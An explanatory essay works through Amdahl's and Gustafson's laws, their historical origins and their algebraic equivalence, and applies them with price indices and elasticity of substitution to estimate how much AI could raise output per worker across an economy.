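# Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law applied to economy-wide AI speedup

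## The two laws and how they fit together

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science for how much faster a whole job gets when only some of its steps get faster. It comes from Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM. The job can never take less time than the steps that stayed slow, however fast the others become. Gustafson's law came some twenty years later from John Gustafson, who worked on machines with many processors at Sandia National Laboratories. It covers the case where people respond to a faster machine by giving it a bigger job. The gain is then more work done in the same time, and it can be many times larger than the speedup Amdahl's law allows for a fixed job.

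Neither formula is specific to computers, so both apply to a factory, an office or a whole economy in which AI speeds up some steps but not others. Suppose that 30% of the work stays as it is and 70% becomes 100 times faster. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 3.26 and Gustafson's gives 70.3, a gap large enough that it matters where it comes from.

### Amdahl's case against many processors

A processor carries out instructions one after another. By the mid-1960s engineers saw two ways to build a faster computer. They could speed up the single processor, or have many processors work on parts of the same problem at once, which is called parallel computing. Amdahl (1967) defended the single-processor approach at a conference in Atlantic City against "prophets" who had said for over a decade that it had reached its limits. Amdahl recalled in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007) that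 IBM particularly wanted a comparison with Daniel Slotnick's proposed Illiac IV, a rival machine in which a single control unit would direct many arithmetic units.

In 1967, Amdahl observed that for about ten years, data management housekeeping had made up some 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs. This work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. This range can be reconstructed from the shares. If 20% of a job (half of 40%) never speeds up, the whole job can run at most 1/0.20 = 5 times faster; a third of 40% puts the limit at 7.5.

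Amdahl also pointed out that real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and that different effects spread through them at different speeds. He estimated that these irregularities would cut a parallel machine's performance by a further factor of roughly three to ten, compared with a simplified version of the same problem.

Amdahl's published paper contains no equation. He showed the formula on his slides, according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), and used it to argue that the Illiac IV would run only two to four times faster despite having 64 processors. Three years later, Willis Ware repeated the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law", a name Amdahl himself never used. Amdahl recalled that nobody in the audience challenged the formula, but that some thought he had made the slow part of the work too large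 by capping the parallel part at 50%.

The derivation takes three lines. Let the original job take one unit of time, and split that time into an unaccelerated share s and an accelerated share p = 1 − s. Let N, the acceleration factor, be how many times faster the accelerated steps become (in computing, the number of processors). The unaccelerated steps still take s, the others now take p/N, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

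speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

As N grows without limit, p/N shrinks to nothing and the speedup approaches 1/s. That is the ceiling.

A 100-hour job with s = 0.3 has 30 hours of work that cannot be accelerated. Making the other 70 hours of work ten times faster (N = 10) cuts the job to 37 hours, a speedup of 2.70. At N = 100, those 70 hours shrink to 0.7 and the job takes 30.7 hours, a speedup of 3.26. Further acceleration can save at most the remaining 0.7 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

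Real tools rarely speed up every step by the same factor, but the formula extends to that case. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, writes the overall speedup as a weighted harmonic mean, which is found by dividing each step's share of the original time by that step's speedup, adding the results and taking the reciprocal. If 30% of the job stays as it is, 35% becomes 10 times faster and 35% becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup is 2.98. This is lower than if the whole 70% became 100 times faster, because going from 100 to 1,000 times faster saves almost no further time, and the steps that are only 10 times faster take longer than they would at 100.

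### Gustafson's objection

By the mid-1980s manufacturers were selling machines with hundreds or thousands of processors, and Amdahl's formula was the standard reason to doubt them. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. Denning (1988) pointed out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a limit of 200 amounts to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential, since 1/0.005 = 200.

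Gustafson and two colleagues at Sandia collected the $100 in March 1988. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports that their 1,024-processor machine achieved speedups of 1,021 for a program that computes stress in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow. It gives the serial fraction of these programs, the computing term for the unaccelerated share, as 0.4 to 0.8 percent. With those percentages and N = 1,024, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200. The measured speedups were five to nine times as large.

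Gustafson's explanation was that, outside academic research, nobody runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. An engineer with a bigger machine uses a finer grid or more time steps, adding detail until the run takes about as long as he is willing to wait. It is therefore more realistic to treat the running time as constant and let the problem grow. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, but loading the program, starting up, and reading and writing data take about as long for a big simulation as for a small one.

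Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) show this with the wave program in their full paper, *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*. They first ran it on a grid of 192 by 192 points. One processor took 12,780 seconds, about three and a half hours, and all 1,024 together did the same job in 20 seconds, 637 times faster. Then they gave each processor its own 192-by-192 patch, making a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points. That run took 12,824 seconds, almost exactly as long as one processor had spent on the small grid, but covered 1,024 times as many points. The team estimated that a single processor would have needed five months for the large grid. They had to extrapolate because the data would not fit in one processor's memory.

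Across the three programs, the speedup was between 502 and 637 for a job of fixed size and between 1,009 and 1,020 for the enlarged job (a little below the figures in Gustafson's shorter article). Even the fixed-size results were far better than the sceptics had expected, but they were consistent with Amdahl's law, which gives a speedup of 637 on 1,024 processors when s is 0.0006.

Gustafson took the formula for the enlarged job from a colleague at Sandia, E. Barsis. It starts from the other end. Let the run on the accelerated machine take one unit of time, and call the unaccelerated and accelerated shares of that run s′ and p′. The original machine would take just as long over the unaccelerated steps and N times as long over the rest, so it would need s′ + p′N in all. Since the accelerated run took one unit, this is also the ratio of the two times:

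scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

With s′ = 0.3 and N = 100, the speedup is 0.3 + 70 = 70.3. If the accelerated machine runs for 100 hours, it spends 30 on slow steps and 70 on fast ones. The old machine would have needed 30 + 7,000 = 7,030 hours for the same work. For a given s′, the speedup rises linearly with N and has no ceiling.

The scaled speedup measures work done, and Denning warned against reading it as the growth in the size of the problem. If a method needs n² operations for a problem of size n, a problem twice as large takes four times as many processors. Similarly, the big wave simulation had 1,024 times as many points, but its grid was only 32 times finer in each direction, and each time step covered a correspondingly shorter stretch of physical time. The machine did about a thousand times as much computing, but that figure doesn't measure how much more the answer was worth to an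 engineer.

### Converting one formula into the other

Denning, who directed a computer science institute at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported that within days of the prize, national newspapers and the magazine *Science* were suggesting that the Sandia group had disproved a basic law of computing and surprised the field. He disagreed with both claims. Many researchers with substantial government funding were already close to the same result, and he wrote that both measures of speedup follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about how problem size relates to the number of processors. Amdahl stayed out of the argument. When he heard of the claimed refutation some years later, he said only that the formula described the Illiac IV, which had a single control unit.

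The supposed contradiction persisted because the two formulas use the same word for two different percentages, a problem Shi (1996) identified in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*. Amdahl's s is the slow steps' share of the running time on the original machine. Gustafson's s′ is their share on the accelerated machine, which is much larger because the time spent on the fast steps has shrunk by a factor of N. Putting a value of 0.3 measured on the accelerated run into Amdahl's formula therefore describes a different job.

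Both jobs from the running example, worked through in hours with N = 100, look like this:

| | The old job, finished sooner | A bigger job in the old time |
|---|---|---|
| Unaccelerated steps | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Accelerated steps at the old speed | 70 hours | 7,000 hours |
| Accelerated steps at the new speed | 0.7 hours | 70 hours |
| Whole job at the old speed | 100 hours | 7,030 hours |
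| Whole job at the new speed | 30.7 hours | 100 hours |
| Unaccelerated share of the old time (s) | 30% | 0.43% |
| Unaccelerated share of the new time (s′) | 97.7% | 30% |
| Speedup by either formula | 3.26 | 70.3 |

In the right-hand column, the slow steps would fill 30 of 7,030 hours on the original machine, so s = 0.3/70.3, or 0.43 percent. Amdahl's formula then gives 1/(0.0043 + 0.9957/100), which is 70.3. The conversion also works in the other direction. In the left-hand column, the slow steps fill 97.7 percent of the accelerated run, and Gustafson's formula with s′ = 0.977 gives 3.26.

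The general conversion is

s = s′ / (s′ + p′N)

and it holds for any numbers. Write T for s′ + p′N, the time on the original machine. Then s is s′/T and p is p′N/T, so s + p/N equals (s′ + p′)/T, which is 1/T, and Amdahl's speedup is T. Another way to see it is that both formulas average the same two numbers, 1 for the slow steps and N for the fast ones. Amdahl's is the harmonic mean weighted by shares of the old time, and Gustafson's is the ordinary arithmetic mean weighted by shares of the new time.

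When Shi applied the conversion to the Sandia programs, their serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent became 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent on a single processor. With those values, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016. Shi concluded that there is "only one law but two different formulations" and said Gustafson's article mixed them up. He was right about that, because the article defines s on the serial machine and then quotes percentages from the parallel one. The criticism is less fair to Gustafson's group, whose longer paper gives both an s′ of 0.0034 and an s of about 0.000003 for the wave program. That s amounts to 44 seconds of overhead in five months of computing.

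Others have reached the same equivalence by slightly different routes, so there is no mathematical reason to choose one law over the other. *Model of parallel performance*, a US Air Force report on work from the second half of 1988, reconciled the two formulas. Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, derived one law from the other in a few lines and said the popular belief that Gustafson's law had overturned Amdahl's was mistaken. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, rewrites Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, with a parallel share that changes as the machine grows.

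Gustafson's straight line assumes a fixed s′, but s′ changes with N for a given job, so the line does not show how much a faster machine would speed up that job. Suppose the 7,030-hour job stays the same and N goes from 100 to 1,000. The fast steps drop from 70 hours to 7, the job takes 37 hours, and the speedup is 190. Leaving s′ at 0.3 would give 700.3, which is the speedup for a different job that would have taken the original machine 70,030 hours. The speedup for any particular job, however large, cannot exceed 1/s, which is about 234 for the 7,030-hour job.

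Both formulas also assume that the original and the accelerated machine perform the same steps, and Shi showed how easily a program can break that condition. In some simple sorting methods, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Splitting a list of 1,000 items into ten lists of 100 reduces the comparisons from about a million to about 100,000, plus the work of merging the ten results. Ten processors can then look more than ten times faster than one, but most of that gain comes from the better method, which a single processor could also use.

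### Holding the work fixed or the time

Both columns of the table can start from the same job, which takes 100 hours before the acceleration, 30 of them on slow steps. After the acceleration, the owner can finish the same job in 30.7 hours, or use the full 100 hours to do 100 times as much of the fast kind of work, with the slow steps still taking 30 hours. If the fast work grows tenfold instead, the job takes 37 hours. The old machine would have needed 730, so the speedup is 19.7. If the fast work grows by a factor of 1,000, the job takes 730 hours and the speedup is 95.9. Karbowski's algebra covers the whole range. As the fast work grows and the slow steps do not, the slow share of the original time falls towards zero, and the speedup from Amdahl's own formula approaches N.

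*The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)*, a model of people working with AI agents, applies the same choice to office work. In the model, the parts of a task that are new and need human thought correspond to s. Agents can help people finish a fixed set of problems sooner, in which case Amdahl's law limits the speedup, or they can take on more routine problems in the same time, which is Gustafson's case.

For an economy, then, the speedup depends on more than s = 0.3 and N = 100. It matters whether people do the same work in less time or work the same hours and produce more. If they produce more, the speedup also depends on whether there is enough work of the kind AI speeds up, and whether the slow steps still take 30 hours as everything else grows.

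## What a speedup of the whole economy would mean

The two laws can be applied to an economy by replacing running time with labour time. The parts of a program become tasks, which are steps in production that people or machines can do. The speedup becomes the factor by which output per worker rises when hours stay the same. Suppose 100 people make everything they consume. Thirty do work that AI does not change, and the other seventy do work that AI makes 100 times faster.

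If every product still needs the same amount of each task, then what these 100 people used to make now takes 30 of them on the slow tasks and 0.7 on the fast ones, which frees the other 69.3. Until the freed people move to other tasks, total output doesn't rise at all, because every product needs some slow work and the same 30 people are still doing all of it. Once they have spread out over the tasks, the 100 people produce 3.26 times as much as before, and nearly 98 of them do slow work. Amdahl's law gives this final figure, so it assumes that workers have already retrained where necessary, for example from accounting to nursing.

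Economists usually weight tasks by cost, since an hour of a surgeon's time costs more than an hour of a cleaner's, and machines cost money too. The unaccelerated share s is then a share of total cost. In the example everyone earns the same and labour is the only cost, so each task's share of hours equals its share of cost.

### Amdahl's argument for an economy

Written out, the argument has five premises:

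1. AI makes some tasks N times faster and leaves the others, which take up a share s of all labour time, as slow as before.
2. More of the fast work cannot make up for a shortage of the slow work.
3. Each extra unit of output takes as much slow work as the last one did.
4. No task moves from the slow group to the fast group.
5. People work the same total hours as before and can move to whichever tasks are short of workers.

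It follows that output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(s + p/N), which cannot exceed 1/s.

Premises 2 and 3 can fail independently. Premise 2 fails for recorded music, because many listeners will accept a recording in place of a live band. Premise 3 fails for car design, because designing a model takes the same number of hours whether the factory builds a thousand cars or a million. Gustafson in effect denied premise 3 with his point about loading a program. If premise 3 fails completely, the slow work of thirty people is enough for any amount of output, and the other seventy can produce 100 times as much as before. Producing that much with the old methods would have taken 7,030 people, which is 70.3 times the original 100 and matches Gustafson's figure.

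Premise 1 needs a value for s, and the available values are unreliable. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay that draws Amdahl's curve for knowledge work, points out that the published estimates of the human share come from studies of how people spend their time now. None measures the minimum human time the work requires. If people spend hours on things they could drop, the estimate of s is too high and the resulting ceiling on the speedup is too low.

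Another possible objection is that an economy is too unlike a single program for any of this to apply. One commenter on *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed with the title but thought the connections dense enough that Amdahl's law is still a fair approximation. A thought experiment in the same discussion supports premise 2. If the number of factories, trains and mines doubled overnight, there would be nobody to run the extra ones.

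### Three meanings of "serial"

The term "serial fraction" suited Amdahl's housekeeping instructions because they seemed to have to run in order, extra processors could not speed them up, and the program could not do without them. In an economy, a step can have any one of these properties without the other two.

The order of steps limits how soon a builder can finish one house, because the roof can't go on before the walls are up. It doesn't limit how many houses the firm finishes in a year, because one crew can be roofing while another raises walls next door. That is why none of the five premises mentions order. Steps that must happen in order can also get faster. An AI system has to draft a contract before it can check the draft, but it may do both within minutes. Amdahl's remedy in 1967, a faster single processor, speeds up sequential steps as well as any others.

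Bathing care home residents is the reverse case. The work isn't sequential, because a thousand carers can do it at the same time. But if AI doesn't make a bath any quicker, each carer still bathes the same number of residents in a day.

Whether a slow step limits everything else also depends on whether people can do without it. A postman walks his round no faster than he did in 1980, but email has replaced many of the letters he used to carry. Other slow steps have no replacement. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti build a model of the US economy in which every task is essential. In that model, total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of other tasks is infinite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide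 which matrix to invert.

Amdahl's ceiling on output per worker comes only from steps that AI doesn't speed up and that are also hard to replace. Calling these steps "serial" can mislead, because someone could show that a care home's work runs in parallel and wrongly conclude that the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

### What automating one industry could add

If AI takes over an industry completely, at no cost, then N is infinite for that industry and the speedup equals the ceiling. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, writes this ceiling as 1/(1 − x) in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory. Here x is the industry's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so automating all of it could multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%. Barak puts cognitive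 labour at 30% of GDP or more, which is half of all labour income. Automating 30% of GDP would multiply GDP by 1/0.7, a rise of about 43% (he rounds it down to 42%).

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) makes the same point by supposing that the price of software falls to zero. Output would rise, but growth would be nowhere near infinite. The 2% is what the economy could make with the people and money that now go into software. The figure leaves out the value of whatever people might do with vastly more software than they have today, so it depends on premise 2. It also leaves out effects on other industries. Barak notes that if AI discovers ideas that make those industries more productive, its contribution can exceed the ceiling. In Amdahl's terms, such discoveries would speed up steps that the calculation had counted as slow.

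For research work, Barak uses a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, which is Amdahl's formula with different symbols. If the automated tasks used to take 90% of a researcher's time, the researcher can do at most ten times as much as before.

The ceiling limits the level of output but not how fast output grows on the way there. Spread over ten years, a 43% rise adds about 3.6% a year to growth, which Barak gives as 3.5%. Over thirty years, it adds 1.2% a year. If the whole rise came in one year, that would be the fastest year of growth in American history, and AI would add nothing more from the same source the following year. A forecaster who accepts the running example's ceiling of 3.33 could therefore still expect output to grow by 6.2% a year for twenty years.

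If the people doing slow tasks get 1% better at them every year for reasons unrelated to AI, the ceiling on what the economy can produce also rises by 1% a year, indefinitely. Growth in the long run then depends on the slow tasks. Past growth looks a bit like this. Barak observes that US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though the power of computer chips grew by about 40% a year for decades. He mentions two explanations, and the steady 2% fits both. People may have been the bottleneck, as Amdahl's argument would have it, or new ideas may have become harder to find, in which case it took ever faster computers just to keep growth where it was.

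### Where the two laws agree

For small speedups it hardly matters which law applies. The slope of Amdahl's formula, which is how much the total speedup rises for a small rise in N, is

(p/N²) / (s + p/N)²

The slope of Amdahl's formula at N = 1 is p, because s + p = 1. The slope of Gustafson's formula is p′ at every N. At N = 1 nothing has sped up yet, so the old and new runs are the same and p′ equals p. The two formulas therefore give nearly the same gain when the speedup is small. If 70% of the work becomes 10% faster, Amdahl's formula gives a gain of 6.8% and Gustafson's gives 7%.

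This slope is given by Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one part of an economy, the aggregate gain equals that part's share of costs times the local gain. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) illustrates the theorem with a loss. The world spends about $500 billion on integrated circuits. If making them becomes 5% less productive, they cost about 5% more, and the long-run loss is about 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion.

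When the parts are whole industries, each industry's weight is its sales divided by GDP. These weights add up to more than one. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) attributes this to the goods that industries sell to each other. For example, the weights include both a mill's sales of flour and a bakery's sales of bread made from that flour, while GDP counts only the bread. If the mill and the bakery both become 1% more productive, bread production benefits from both improvements. Sales weights work for Hulten's theorem, but they can't serve as the s and p of Amdahl's law, which have to add up to one.

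The theorem applies to small changes, after everyone has had time to adjust. Elliott and Jackson show that it can greatly underestimate losses in the short run. A 5% shortage of circuits stops production of 5% of the final goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure. Elliott and Jackson also quote a 2013 remark by the economist Lawrence Summers about a power failure that cut off 80% of electricity. Without electricity, he said, "there wasn't really going to be much economy", but he joked that some economists would put the loss at no more than about 3%, because electricity was only 4% of the economy.

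A sudden speedup raises output less at first than it does later, because workers need time to move from jobs that AI has sped up, such as accounting, to jobs that it has not, such as nursing. A sudden shortage follows the opposite pattern, reducing output most at the start.

The size of a productivity change matters even after everyone has adjusted. Baqaee and Farhi, in *Research Agenda*, compare the US electricity industry with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight, but nobody believes that losing either would do the same damage. They also expect losing electricity to hurt far more than extra electricity would help. Amdahl's formula has the same asymmetry. If an industry with 3% of costs becomes ten times more productive, total output rises by 2.8%, but if it becomes ten times less productive, output falls by 21%.

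The phrase "local gain" becomes ambiguous when gains are large. A task that takes half as long costs 50% less, but the people doing it are 100% more productive. With p = 0.7, multiplying the share by the cost saving gives an aggregate gain of 35%, multiplying it by the productivity gain gives 70%, and Amdahl's formula gives 54%. Using the productivity gain makes the overall speedup 1 + p(N − 1), which equals s + pN, Gustafson's formula. Extending Hulten's theorem linearly, far beyond the small gains it covers, can therefore also produce Gustafson's formula.

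The error in the straight-line estimate depends on how cost shares change along the way. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, calls changes in sales shares the key statistic for large shocks. In the example of the 100 people, slow work rises from 30% of costs to nearly 98%, so each further improvement in the fast tasks counts for less than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimated the effect of such shifts on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. They found that the growing weight of slow-growing bottleneck industries reduced its growth in the United States from 1948 to 2014 by 20 percentage points.

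### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

The economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to produce a well-known low estimate of how much AI will raise productivity. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025; working paper 2024), he multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison of two such estimates, lists his inputs. Tasks that GPT-4 could in principle help with made up 18 to 19% of the wage bill. Using AI would be profitable for about a quarter of those tasks. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, AI typically cut an hour's task to about 45 minutes.

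A quarter of 18.5% is 4.6% of the wage bill, and saving a quarter of that cuts the wage bill by about 1.2%. Wages are roughly 60% of all costs, so total costs fall by about 0.7%. Acemoglu's figure in the 2024 version was 0.71% over ten years. He then lowered it to less than 0.55%, arguing that many of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn because the right decision depends on context and success has no objective measure.

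Tyler Cowen, replying on the blog Marginal Revolution (2024), pointed out that Acemoglu's 0.71% gain was for a whole decade, or 0.07% a year. He would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure.

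The share of tasks is one of the choices that can change the result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework but counted a job as exposed when AI could automate at least half of its activities. Under such a rule, a job with 49% of its activities open to automation adds nothing to the exposed share.

*AI Economics* compares Acemoglu's inputs with figures that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026. The share of the wage bill is almost the same, at 18 to 20%. But in the conversations Anthropic studied, its model Claude made tasks 9 to 12 times faster, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the earlier experiments. The resulting gain is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. The paper's own table suggests two about equally large causes for the gap between the estimates, although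 the paper attributes all of it to the faster tasks. Cutting an hour to 6 minutes saves 90% of the time, compared with Acemoglu's 25%, which multiplies the result by 3.6. Anthropic's estimate also omits the one-in-four filter, on the reasoning that people wouldn't use Claude for a task if it weren't cost-effective. Omitting the filter multiplies the result by four.

With both changes, Acemoglu's method multiplies a share of 19%, a time saving of 90% and a wage share of 60% to give about 10% over a decade, or 1% a year. That is within the adjusted range. It may still be too high, because conversations have no control group and people tend to bring an AI system the tasks it is good at. But Acemoglu's original number is out of date as a forecast, because it is based on GPT-4 and the experiments of 2022 and 2023.

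With inputs like these, making AI even faster would matter little unless it also reached more tasks. The tasks it speeds up account for 19% of wages, and so about 11% of all costs. Amdahl's formula gives a gain of 11% if those tasks become ten times faster and 13% if they become infinitely fast.

### How prices decide between 3.26 and 70.3

So far output per worker has been a single number. But suppose an economy makes 100 times as many computer programs and no more haircuts. We need prices to add the two together, and the measured growth in total output depends greatly on which year's prices we use.

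Suppose the 100 people don't change jobs after all. Thirty keep cutting hair and seventy keep writing programs. Before the speedup, each person made one unit a day, and haircuts and programs both sold for $1. Now each programmer makes 100 programs a day, and a program costs one cent. People still spend 30% of their money on haircuts and 70% on programs.

| | Old output: 30 haircuts, 70 programs | New output: 30 haircuts, 7,000 programs | Growth |
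|---|---|---|---|
| At old prices | $100 | $7,030 | 70.3 times |
| At new prices | $30.70 | $100 | 3.26 times |

Gustafson's number comes from the old prices and Amdahl's from the new ones, because prices in this example are just labour time. The new output valued at old prices is the time the old methods would have taken to make it, which is how Gustafson measured his speedup. The old output valued at new prices is the time it would take to make today, which shows how many times over the same people could now make it, and this is Amdahl's measure. In general, with fixed shares of time, old prices give s + pN and new prices give 1/(s + p/N). For computers, putting 0.3 into both formulas described two different jobs, whereas here both numbers describe the same change.

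Measuring growth at old prices overstates it. People paid a dollar for a program when there were only 70, and they used those for whatever they needed most, but hardly anyone would have paid a dollar for the seven-thousandth. Measuring at new prices understates growth, because it values even the first and most useful programs at a cent each. In 1995, when the US government was preparing to change its method, Jack Triplett addressed this choice in a note that accompanied Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*. He wrote that there was no single correct answer, because each year's prices are equally valid. He recommended the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two results. In his example, growth factors of 1.20 and 1.06 gave 1.13. This measure is called the Fisher index, after the economist Irving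 Fisher, and for the haircut economy it is √(70.3 × 3.26), or 15.1.

The other remedy is to compare only neighbouring years, whose prices are similar, and multiply the yearly growth factors together. Statisticians call this chaining. Let programmers become 1% more productive. Programs are 70% of spending, so total output rises by about 0.7%, whichever year's prices one uses. As long as the spending shares stay at 30 and 70%, every further 1% adds another 0.7%. Carried on in tiny steps up to N, this gives

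chained growth = N^p

which for N = 100 and p = 0.7 is 25.1. Here is how the four measures compare when the time and spending shares stay fixed:

| Acceleration factor (N) | New prices (Amdahl) | Fisher index, one step | Continuous chaining | Old prices (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 4.44 | 5.01 | 7.30 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 15.1 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

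Measured growth also depends on how gradually the improvement arrives. If N goes from 1 to 100 within one year, the Fisher index rises by a factor of 15.1. If N instead increases tenfold in each of two years, the index rises by a factor of 19.7, and if the change is split into ten equal steps, it rises by a factor of 24.8.

Charles Jones worked through a similar case in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a letter for the San Francisco Fed (2002). Consumers spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output not at all. At fixed prices, computers gradually become almost all of measured output and its growth approaches 10% a year, even though people still spend half their money on oranges. Chained growth stays at 5%, which corresponds to N^p with p = 0.5.

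Falling computer prices led the United States to change how it measures GDP growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, used to value every year's output at the prices of one base year. In *Chain-weighting*, an article for the New York Fed, Steindel (1995) reports that computer prices fell by an average of 11% a year between 1985 and 1995, while the quantity of computing equipment that businesses bought grew by 20.9% a year. He shows how much the base year matters with an imaginary economy of potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, its output rises from 10,000 bags of chips and one computer to 13,000 bags and eight computers, while the price of a computer falls from $10,000 to $1,250. Total output grows by 253% at 1977 prices, by 53% at 1992 prices, and by 108% on a simplified chained measure.

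The bureau switched to a chained Fisher index in 1996. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US economic growth for 1998 under the old method, using different base years. Growth would have been 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

Some people objected at the time that the new method would hide a growth spurt driven by high technology. Steindel replied that there was little evidence of such a spurt, and that moving the base year from 1987 to 1992 would also have lowered the figures for recent growth. A drawback of the new method is that the parts of chained GDP no longer add up to the whole. Jones found that equipment and software investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1950 to 10% in 2000 when measured by actual spending. Dividing the inflation-adjusted series instead gives a rise from 3% to nearly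 12%, and such a "share" can in principle exceed 100%. Estimates of s and p for Amdahl's law should therefore use actual spending.

John Wentworth argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. In his example, the price of brass falls tenfold and people use five times as much of it, while the price and consumption of apples stay the same. Output triples at old prices but grows by 36% at new ones. He knew that the American figures are chained but thought his conclusion still held. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post disagreed, arguing that if people always spend the same fraction of their income on each good, chained GDP follows their welfare exactly, however cheap some goods become. The haircut economy supports the commenter's argument, since its chained growth of 25.1 is far above the 3.26 at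 new prices. Wentworth's description fits better when people spend a shrinking fraction of their income on the cheap good.

If people insist on haircuts and programs in fixed proportions, most of the programmers become hairdressers and output of both products rises by a factor of 3.26. Every index then gives 3.26, because the choice of prices makes no difference when all quantities grow by the same factor. The choice of index matters only if people take more programs relative to haircuts. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do so.

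## How far more of one output can replace another

A car needs one body and one engine. If engines become almost free, a carmaker still buys one per car, because a second engine is no help without a second body. But many tea drinkers will switch to coffee if it becomes much cheaper. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. σ is 0 for engines and bodies, since the ratio stays at one to one whatever the prices, and probably well above 1 for tea and coffee.

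When σ is 1, a 1% fall in the price of coffee relative to tea leads people to drink 1% more coffee relative to tea, so coffee's share of spending on the two drinks stays the same. The product that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending when σ is above 1 and a shrinking share when σ is below 1.

Amdahl's law, applied to an economy, assumes that σ is 0, but most pairs of products are less rigid than that.

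### One formula for both laws

Let the thirty hairdressers and seventy programmers change jobs whenever they like. Everyone then earns the same wage, so the price of a product is the labour it takes. When programming becomes N times faster, programs become N times cheaper relative to haircuts. If σ is the same at all prices, people now buy N^σ times as many programs per haircut. Each program costs 1/N of what it did, so spending on programs relative to haircuts changes by a factor of N^σ/N, or N^(σ−1). The split of spending between haircuts and programs goes from s : p to s : pN^(σ−1). All of this money pays for labour, so the workforce divides in the same way, and programmers make up a share of

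pN^(σ−1) / (s + pN^(σ−1))

By Hulten's theorem, making programmers another 1% faster raises total output by this share of 1%. Adding up all the small improvements from 1 to N, which is an integral, gives output per worker as a multiple of its old level:

output per worker = (s + pN^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula is Amdahl's. When σ = 2, both are 1 and the formula is s + pN, Gustafson's expression. The second exponent is undefined at σ = 1 because it involves dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches N^p, the chained growth of an economy with fixed spending shares.

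If σ is below 1, N^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero as N grows, and output per worker approaches a ceiling of s^(−1/(1−σ)). If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. For the running example, with s = 0.3 and N = 100:

| σ | Output per worker | Ceiling | People doing slow work, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 97.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.92 | 5.58 | 91.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.30 | 11.1 | 81.1 |
| 0.75 | 13.5 | 123 | 57.5 |
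| 1 | 25.1 | none | 30 |
| 2 | 70.3 | none | 0.4 |

Small differences in σ change the results a lot. Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 more than doubles the gain and more than triples the ceiling. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling also becomes less informative, because output gets near it only after very large speedups. At σ = 0.75, programming would have to become about 23,000 times faster for output to reach half the ceiling.

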